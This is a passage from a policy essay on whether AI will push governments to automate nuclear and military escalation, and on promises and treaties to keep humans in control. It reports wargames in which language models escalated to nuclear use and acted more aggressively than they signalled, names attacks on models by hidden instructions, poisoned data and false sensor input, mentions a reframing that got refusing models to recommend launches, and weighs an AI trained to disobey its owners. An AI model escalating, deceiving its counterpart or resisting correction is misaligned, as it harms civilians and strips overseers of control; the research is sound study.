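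Viteznik justifies the exemption for incoming weapons by saying that the target is a projectile already in flight, so physics sets the time limit. That reasoning doesn't fully cover interceptors in orbit, which would have to fire before anyone could be sure where a rocket was going, and the rocket might be carrying a satellite. Judging by the American Physical Society's figures for interceptors near North Korea, a five-second delay would shorten their reach by about 20 km, far less than a 30-second delay would.

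The rule would achieve little, because an officer can refuse in five seconds but can seldom check anything in that time. Viteznik concedes that it would not by itself have solved the Tornado operator's problem. Its main use would be to stop designers from eliminating the officer's decision time.

### The fear of losing quickly

Speed can lead to escalation even if nobody has made a threat. Michael Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examines this danger. According to GovAI's summary of his talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he concentrates on two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat.

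Horowitz returned to the argument in 2026, writing that leaders may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation if they fear losing a conventional war too fast to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. The fear is enough to cause this, even if war has not actually become that fast.

The same fear can encourage a first strike. Suppose that war does 100 units of damage to the loser and 10 to the winner, that peace does none, and that whoever strikes first wins six times in ten. A leader who strikes first then suffers 46 units on average, and one who is struck first suffers 64, so attacking is better only if the other side is more than 72 per cent likely to attack. If faster weapons let the first striker win nine times in ten, the averages become 19 and 91, and the threshold falls to 21 per cent. It falls even though neither leader doubts the other's will or has tried to look committed.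 Automation that mainly helps the defender would raise the threshold again.

Horowitz also points out that nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly. He thinks governments will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. But some countries run conventional and nuclear forces through shared command systems, so even a conventional attack could put their nuclear forces at risk.

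### Launch on warning

Launch on warning leaves the decision with a person but shortens the time to make it. In its 2022 nuclear review, the American government promised to keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to starting or ending nuclear use. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, but detecting it, checking the warning and transmitting an order would use up much of that time.

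Launching before Soviet warheads landed would have had some military use even if Moscow could never have learned that Washington might do it, since American missiles might have destroyed Soviet weapons that had not yet been fired. But the main benefit was deterrence, which required Moscow to know, because an enemy is discouraged from attacking silos only if it expects them to be empty when its warheads arrive. Credibility is therefore part of the motive for planning to launch early. Podvig's suggestion that Russia published its launch-on-warning doctrine mainly to make an attacker less certain is consistent with this.

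The enemy mainly has to believe that the missiles can launch in time. It can still hope that the president will refuse to launch them. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an automated American command system would also address that hope, although they argued for it because of time pressure.

Air-defence crews, drone pilots and network defenders are losing control because of speed, jamming and cost. Those reasons would hold even if no enemy ever found out, so these cases only look like attempts to commit to a threat. The same is true of the automation in Golden Dome, though perhaps not of the shield itself. A credibility motive is easier to find in launch on warning, and it would be clearest if a government made a point of announcing that its retaliation was automatic.

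## Whether advanced AI will increase the pressure to automate escalation

Since the 1960s, governments have been able to announce automatic retaliation based on sensors and a simple rule. Advanced AI adds to the pressure to automate escalation only if it makes such a threat more useful or makes governments feel they need it more.

### Finer threats

A simple trigger suits a threat to respond to something unmistakable, such as a nuclear explosion on home soil. Most of what rivals do to one another is smaller and harder to classify. A rule that fires whenever a foreign ship enters certain waters would treat a trawler with a broken engine the same as a landing force, and a rival who knows the rule can stop just short of triggering it. Software that combines radar tracks, intercepted messages and news reports could apply a subtler rule. It might cut off a port's electricity if coastguard vessels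 blocked a harbour for a day, and sink a ship only if troops landed.

That would make it easier to use Schelling's remedy for a rival who takes small pieces, which was to divide the punishment into small pieces too. Suppose each piece is worth 2 to both sides. Punishing the rival for taking one would leave it with a net loss of 1 and the threatening side with a loss of 4. A person would let the piece go, since losing 2 is better than losing 4, but a program would punish every time.

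A mistake also does much less harm here than in a nuclear war. Suppose the rival takes a piece every two years on average if an officer can cancel the punishment, and every ten years if nobody can. If officers would catch nine in ten false triggers, removing the override is worthwhile if false triggers come no more than about once in six years. In the nuclear example with a loss of 1,000, even one false trigger in 900 years was too many.

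AI may therefore add most to the pressure to automate threats well below nuclear war. But the calculation assumes that the rival accepts the punishment and stops. If it answers each small punishment with a larger one, the total loss will be more than 4.

### Fear of losing the leaders

Recent progress in AI means that a country's claim to have automated a nuclear launch is now technically plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to be strongest for countries that fear decapitation or a quick conventional defeat.

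The 2026 war in Iran gave governments another reason to worry about decapitation. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) reports that on the first day the United States struck about 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. The attackers had unprecedented knowledge of where Iranian leaders were and killed many senior figures, but the structure of the government survived. Bennett doubts that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good.

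A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's nuclear weapons to launch automatically if an attack endangers their command system. The government did not need advanced AI to make that threat, because officers with standing orders could carry it out.

AI may still make leaders more afraid by speeding up the choice of targets. By 2024, the American targeting system Maven, which now includes a language model, had a stated goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, with each person making one every 72 seconds. At that pace, about 20 people could make all 1,000. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for a European think tank, cites the Guardian for the goal and the 72-second figure. A government facing such an enemy might well doubt that its commanders would live long enough to confer.

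As with Perimeter, this fear is a reason to automate retaliation but not to remove the override, unless the government also fears that the enemy will force its leaders to call off the response.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems may rush to make commitments for the same reason, with disastrous results.

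The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a believable threat unless its reputation matters enough. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to one that learns of the commitment before making its own. This gives each agent a reason to commit before it has thought much or learned much about the others, even though all of them would do better if everyone waited.

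Two early commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies heavily but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of the most each could get. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, their demands add up to 117, and each has bound itself to punish the other as a bully.

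People seldom get into such fights, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs may be more prone to them. A person cannot make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI may need only a change to its code to make one. AIs may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect a reputation. But he is not certain that this is a big problem.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, argues the opposite. Its author first argued that an AI could escape the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

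Commitments can also help two sides cooperate. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes AIs that deploy agents bound to instructions others can audit. One AI could then promise to cooperate if and only if the other has committed to the same strategy. The agenda warns that the same ability would let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

This theory applies only loosely to governments. Committing first helps only if the rival finds out in time, and a rival cannot easily check what another country's software will do. A government that doubts it can prove its commitment gains little by hurrying. If two governments hurry anyway, each may bind itself without the other knowing. A waiting period before any commitment took effect would let them withdraw conflicting demands, but each government would still have an override until the period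 ended.

Governments may also race to automate without threatening each other, simply to avoid falling behind. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Mills (2026) recalled the remark that November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report on a dispute among AI companies. Some Anthropic employees thought that people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, while executives at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed giving up human control.

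Amodei replied that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", as quoted by Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. His February remark was about defence against an enemy's weapons, and did not propose automatic retaliation as a way to make threats believable. Its condition, that one side automates only after the other has, might still do little to slow a race. If neither side can see what the other has done, suspicion may be enough to make both automate.

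### Language models in charge of simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves when it makes escalation decisions itself. In the most detailed test, Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two invented superpowers.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw each one described only in words. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

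| | Games in which the model used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins come only from games between different models. In 95 per cent of all games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

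GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more than any other model's when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, losing to every other model it played, and in every game with one. A government that had tested it only without a deadline would have mistaken it for a cautious adviser.

The rules explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a model that made concessions while its opponent did not would lose territory. A large enough lead won the game. The prompts also told some models that their opportunity might not come again. Real leaders may face similar pressures, but they can also strike bargains that leave both sides better off.

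The simulated accidents raised the totals further. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents, all escalatory, and objects that Payne's charts included the results among the models' own actions. Payne does report that both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

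Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, make a broader objection. They study nuclear crises through wargames with human players, and they argue that games between language models produce data about the models but little evidence of how people would behave. They are also unsurprised that the models escalate. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and has much less on how to end a war or tolerate defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on the published record would learn the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but unproven, and propose that strategists write more about restraint.

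Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that the models may not understand "stakes" as people do. That would be hard to fix by training them on more text.

One of the earlier studies, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

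These games measure how readily a model escalates once it is in charge. Payne's games cannot show whether a government has an incentive to put it in charge, because models led both sides from the start and there was no override to remove. After one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent after tactical nuclear use. That is discouraging for a government hoping to coerce a rival that also relies on AI, but it is weak evidence about a frightened human cabinet, which might give way more quickly.

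A better test of the incentive would let human players irrevocably hand their response to a model and tell the other team they had done so. Researchers could then record how often players did this and whether their rivals backed down. The hacking wargame by Schneider and colleagues came closest to this test. Some of its teams chose automated launch, but they did so to make sure they could retaliate.

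### A model as a commitment device

A model that escalates readily could weaken a threat that offers to spare a rival who complies, because such a threat needs a machine that does what its owner has announced and no more. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict but only 27 per cent at middle levels, where 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled. A state that announced a measured punishment and left it to such a model might deliver something much worse. A rival that expected this would have less reason to believe that complying would keep it safe.

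The same model may also give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

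All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Some of that variation came from the test, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model vary its answers. Engineers could turn that setting off, but they would find it harder to remove a model's sensitivity to details that should not matter.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested how the language of a prompt affects a model's recommendations. Nine models played a contest over a fictional resource in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the other side could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part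 when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A rival could hope that a model would refuse to launch, much as it might hope that a reluctant officer would.

Some of this unpredictability resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. But a model's odds, unlike a roulette wheel's, may shift with a translation or a deadline, so its owner could not choose the level of risk or tell the rival what it was.

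A rival might also try to manipulate the model's decisions. Küsters and Conradie describe attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, corrupt its training data, or feed its sensors false information. A rival that could reliably do this would in effect have its own override. A trigger that measures only radiation and ground shock is easier to deceive than a model in some ways, since it checks so little, but a rival cannot influence it with arguments or instructions.

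Owners can change a model too, by giving it new instructions or retraining it. AI developers generally want to keep that power, and Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Researchers call an AI that accepts such correction "corrigible". Corrigibility weakens an automated threat as the officer's key does, because the rival can expect the owner to intervene. An AI that nobody can call off solves that problem, but its owner cannot stop it if it misreads an attack or learned something unintended in training.

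Keeping the model corrigible before a crisis need not weaken the threat much if retraining it requires a day's notice, as switching off a simpler system does. The owner can then fix faults that engineers find in peacetime, but not a fault that first appears in a crisis. Faults may be most likely to appear then, given how much deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior.

A capable AI might offer another solution. It could check an officer's report of a false trigger, which a simple machine has to accept, against satellite pictures and other evidence, and continue the response if the officer was lying. Suppose it judged 90 per cent of honest reports and 90 per cent of dishonest ones correctly. A dishonest report would then have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the response, low enough to protect even the larger prize from earlier, which was worth 40 against a punishment of 60. If officers alone would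 stop 90 per cent of false triggers, they would stop 81 per cent with the AI checking their reports.

However, the errors may not be independent. If the AI raised the false alarm itself, it would probably reject the officer's honest report for the same reason, so the design needs a separate system to judge the report. It also needs an AI trained to disobey its owners when it concludes that they are lying. Developers try to train similar behaviour out of their models, and a government would have to trust the AI to disobey only in this case.

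Even if a model were built this way, it would be hard to prove that to a rival. Küsters and Conradie point out that two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on their training. An inspector might be able to confirm that a missile's wiring contained no cancel switch, but could not confirm that a model would ignore an order to stop.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

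Leaders dislike giving up control even over matters much smaller than nuclear war. Johnson also considers a fully automated launch illegitimate in principle, because the just war tradition requires a proper authority to decide on war. A desperate ruler might ignore that moral objection, but would probably still be held back by the dislike of losing power.

Armed forces also change more slowly than AI does. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania that Horowitz directs, argues that the important factor is how fast militaries can absorb the technology into training, doctrine and routine. If so, a laboratory breakthrough would not put immediate pressure on any nuclear command system. This delay gives less protection in wartime, when armies adopt new weapons quickly.

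AI may also strengthen the alternatives to automatic retaliation. Better analysis of radar and satellite data could expose a false alarm or confirm a real attack sooner, leaving a president more time to decide. Johnson accepts that AI tools could give commanders more time to think, but expects them to speed up war as well, which could offset the gain. Nobody has measured either effect in a real nuclear crisis, so it is unclear whether leaders would have more time or less.

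Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike, and AI could help by keeping communications working under attack. AI could equally help an attacker. Johnson lists cyberattacks, drone swarms and corrupted data among the ways an enemy might stop a retaliation that leaders had ordered.

The attacker would need to be very successful, because with the earlier prize of 10 and punishment of 990, a chance of retaliation just above 1 per cent would deter an attack. Even if AI cut that chance from 90 per cent to 10, the threat would still work with people in charge. The pressure to automate would then come mainly from leaders who did not believe a 10 per cent chance was enough.

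## Promises and laws to keep humans in control

Governments under pressure to remove people from automated decisions can promise one another to keep them involved. But if a human veto weakens a government's bargaining position, a government that promises to keep the veto accepts that disadvantage. A rival will welcome the promise and may see no reason to make the same one. How long such promises last depends on what each side could gain by breaking them.

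### Three games of keeping or removing human control

Suppose two states each choose whether to keep or remove human control of their automated threats. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the result for the state choosing the row, and the second is the result for the state choosing the column. Higher numbers are better, and the numbers are again invented.

If the bargaining advantage of removing control outweighs the extra accidents whatever the other state does, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

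| Prisoner's dilemma | Other state keeps control | Other state removes control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Remove control | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state gains 1 by removing human control, so both remove it and end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The outcomes rank the same way in the earlier example of two governments whose machines could trigger each other.

A pledge doesn't change these figures, so each state would gain by signing it and then breaking it. Inspection alone doesn't help either if the states choose only once, because a state that sees its rival keeping control still gains by removing its own. A penalty works if it takes more than 1 from a state that removes control. If other countries would discover the removal only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

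Inspection is more effective when two states face each other for many years, because each can then keep humans in control only as long as the other does. A state that secretly removed human control would gain 1 a year until its rival found out. It would then lose 1 a year, because both would remove human control for good. If each state values next year's results at 90 per cent of this year's, a state would expect to lose more than it gained by cheating once the yearly chance of discovery is above one in nine.

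Governments that fear accidents more than they want leverage may be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to keep humans in control as long as the other does.

| Assurance | Other state keeps control | Other state removes control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Remove control | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state should keep control here if it sees more than a 50 per cent chance that the other will. A pledge can help, because neither side gains by breaking it while the other honours it. But it is weak evidence of what a state will do, because even a state that planned to remove control would make the same promise. It would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival kept control. Inspection helps more, because each state only needs to see what the other has done. A penalty of 0.5 for removing control would also help, by lowering the required chance from 50 to 25 per cent.

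If two automatic systems would almost certainly drag each other into war, the states are playing Chicken.

| Chicken | Other state keeps control | Other state removes control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Remove control | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each state now wants to remove human control only if the other keeps it, so a one-sided pledge to keep control invites the rival to remove its own. Inspection could make matters worse by showing each state when removal was safe and letting the first state to remove control prove that it had done so. A penalty above 1 would still make keeping control the better choice for both. Without a penalty, two states choosing at the same time might each remove control half the time, so both would remove it one time in four.

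Two rivals may see the same situation as different games. If Moscow saw a prisoner's dilemma and Washington saw an assurance game, Moscow would remove human control whatever Washington did, and Washington would expect this and do the same.

### What governments have promised

In a working paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Britain also promised in its defence AI strategy that year to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

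China made a more limited commitment that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026) quotes this phrase from the American summary of their meeting in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, points out that the statement covers only that decision, not AI elsewhere in the command system.

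Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the Biden-Xi statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. The statement does not mention execution, so computers could carry out a launch without breaking the promise, as long as a person had decided on it.

American rules go further. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a person from "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. In the defence act it passed at the end of that year, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out those decisions. "Positive" means that a person has to do something before a launch, and not merely fail to prevent one. But the declaration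 was a statement of policy and carries no penalty. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges legislators to put firmer rules for military AI into the next defence act.

For other weapons, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve many weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

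Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no pledge to keep human control of nuclear weapons. If Podvig is right about Perimeter, Russian officers may still make the last decision in practice. Russia often makes nuclear threats and may prefer to leave others unsure about human control, though that is only a guess.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, makes the widest demand, calling for human control and oversight of the entire nuclear command, control and communications system. When a committee first voted on the text, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS (2026) reports that no nuclear weapons state supported the resolution.

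Three of those opponents had promised human control in 2022. They may have opposed the resolution partly because of its breadth, since armed forces want to use AI in the parts of the command system that gather and analyse information. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The United States also objected to international rules on principle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation complained that another resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime".

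| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to nuclear decisions | None |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Pentagon | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | Internal rule |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Defence act, 2024 | United States Congress | Human actions in carrying out nuclear decisions | Statement of policy, with no penalty |
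| UN resolution, 2025 | General Assembly | The whole nuclear command system | None |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by an American account | "Major" military operations | None, and no written text |

Perry World House writes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

### Shenzhen and Geneva, November 2026

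Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. China affirmed in its summary, which Lonergan quotes, that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced in its summary a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely.

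The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Judging by the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his wording shifted during the interview from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and then to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A routine drone strike falls under the first phrase but perhaps not under the other two.

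The agreement is known from Bessent's interview, not from a written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A government risks some of its reputation when it breaks a promise, but less if the promise has no published wording.

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November to continue their talks and develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, so the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

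All 128 members of the convention have to agree, so any one of them can block a text, and some observers want states to negotiate elsewhere. That could be quicker, but the countries most likely to automate their threats might stay away. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but China, India and Israel abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Any rules agreed in Geneva would probably not apply to nuclear launches, because the convention deals with conventional weapons.

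### A ban on automatic launch and a duty to involve people

A ban on automatic launch and a requirement to involve people sound alike, but they would allow different machines.

| Design | Is a person involved? | Does a person order the launch after an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The president weighs the evidence and orders a launch | Yes | Yes |
| An officer has ten seconds to approve the machine's choice, and always does | Yes | Yes, but only formally |
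| The president approves responses in advance and the machine carries them out | Yes | No |
| The machine launches unless an officer cancels | Yes | No |

Under the American system that Lowther and McGiffin propose, the president would approve responses in advance. Its supporters could say that a person had kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the president made it before the crisis. The Biden-Xi sentence does not clearly rule out such a system. A rule that every launch needs a person's order, given after the attack, would rule it out. That rule would also forbid a machine that launches unless an officer overrides it.

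Phrases such as "human in the loop" are flexible partly because people can choose what the loop includes. DiNapoli gives the example of cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes switching the system on and steering, but only on the loop if the process is defined as managing speed and distance. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, went further and regarded a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

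DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for a person's involvement. He argues that it encourages officials to "slap a human in" a process and ignores the choices people make earlier, when they design and test a system. He would replace it with a standard of meaningful human control at several stages. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, similarly want governments to discuss exactly how much human control they require and to set limits on where nuclear forces may use AI.

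Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. He warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more imaginative solutions. Automation bias would make them more likely to accept one of those options.

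A government that wants its threats to look automatic also benefits from an officer who always approves. If a rival knows that the government dismisses officers who refuse, the threat is as believable as an automated one, yet the government can truthfully say that a person approves every launch. A vague promise of human control may therefore reduce a government's bargaining power only slightly and prevent few accidents. A promise to give the officer the time, information and freedom to refuse would prevent more accidents, but it would also reduce that bargaining power more.

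### Sanctions, secure forces and a treaty

Schwartz and Horowitz propose three ways to discourage automated launch. Governments could announce in advance that they would impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that intelligence showed was building such a system. Nuclear states could strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike. They could also sign a legally binding ban and write it into their own laws.

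Sanctions could change the choice in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken if they outweighed the gain. But the countries that cause most concern, such as North Korea and Russia, are already under heavy sanctions, so they have less to lose and other governments have few new sanctions to threaten. Accepting sanctions might even help a state convince its rival. An announcement that a launch system is automatic is easy to doubt if it brings no penalty, but a state that makes it knowing it will lose trade shows that it cares about the dispute. Sanctions would make such announcements rarer but more believable.

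Secure forces work differently, because they make it less dangerous to be the only state that keeps human control. If they raise that state's result from 1 to 2.5, keeping control becomes the better choice in the assurance game whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state now does better to keep control if its rival has removed it (2.5 against 2), but still gains by removing control if its rival has kept it (4 against 3). The game becomes a version of Chicken, in which each state still has a reason to remove control first.

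This fits Schwartz and Horowitz's qualification that stronger forces would reduce the motive for automation, at least for defensive purposes. Having more submarines safe at sea would give a government that feared a decapitation strike less reason to automate, but it would not remove the motive of a government that wanted to frighten NATO away from Estonia.

A binding ban would give governments more to lose by cheating, as Schwartz and Horowitz argue, even though they think compliance would be "extremely challenging, if not impossible, to verify". Writing the ban into domestic law would allow more people to obstruct violations. An engineer could refuse an illegal order or leak it, and a legislature could cut off funding. A government could repeal the law, but in a country with an open legislature it would have to do so in public, which would give its rivals some warning.

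These restraints are much weaker where courts and legislatures obey the leader, so the same treaty would bind the United States more tightly than Russia. Domestic law can also call for automatic launch, as North Korea's does.

### Checking that a ban holds

How much verification a ban needs depends on why a state would break it. A state that automates to make its threats believable has to tell its rival, and so reveals its own breach. Other governments may not know whether the announcement is true, but they would not need to know if the treaty banned the claim as well as the machine. A state that bluffed to gain leverage would then be breaking the treaty and could be punished. A ban on such claims would be much easier to enforce than a ban on a hidden program.

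Secret systems are harder to prevent. A government that fears a strike on its leaders may want automatic retaliation even if its rivals don't know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter hidden for years. A government might also build a system secretly and announce it only when a crisis began, when sanctions might come too late to affect its decision.

Inspectors would struggle to find such a system. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026, allowed them to count the warheads on a missile. Software is harder to check because states are unlikely to share it and engineers could change it after an inspection. A physical requirement, such as a launch circuit that only a person can close, would be easier to check, though inspectors would also have to rule out a second, hidden circuit.

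Kimball suggests regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. Reports would help mainly in an assurance game, where each state wants reassurance and has little to gain from deceiving the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that had removed human control would file a false report. Audits could expose the false report, but only if the state let outsiders into its most secret systems.

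Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It accepts that the technology changes quickly, private companies build much of it and governments want to keep their options open, but thinks people often overstate these obstacles. Companies' testing standards, for example, are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing military secrets. Such standards could show that both sides tested their warning software properly, but would do little to show whether an officer was free to refuse an order.

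### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, with contributions from two members of its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure, because the victim might be unable to tell whether a machine had malfunctioned or followed orders.

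Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed forbidding AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China could not use the term for different amounts of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). However, China's disarmament ambassador told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control.

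These are clearer than the promises the two presidents have made, because they name particular acts that a machine may not start. A state might also find these acts hard to hide for long. A cyberattack on a command system leaves traces, even if the victim cannot be sure who ordered it. The rule is therefore easier to police than a ban on automatic retaliation, which nobody can observe until something triggers it.

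Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts how useful the existing crisis line is. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, and Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Automated cyber exchanges could escalate in seconds, so even a prompt call might come after the first few rounds.

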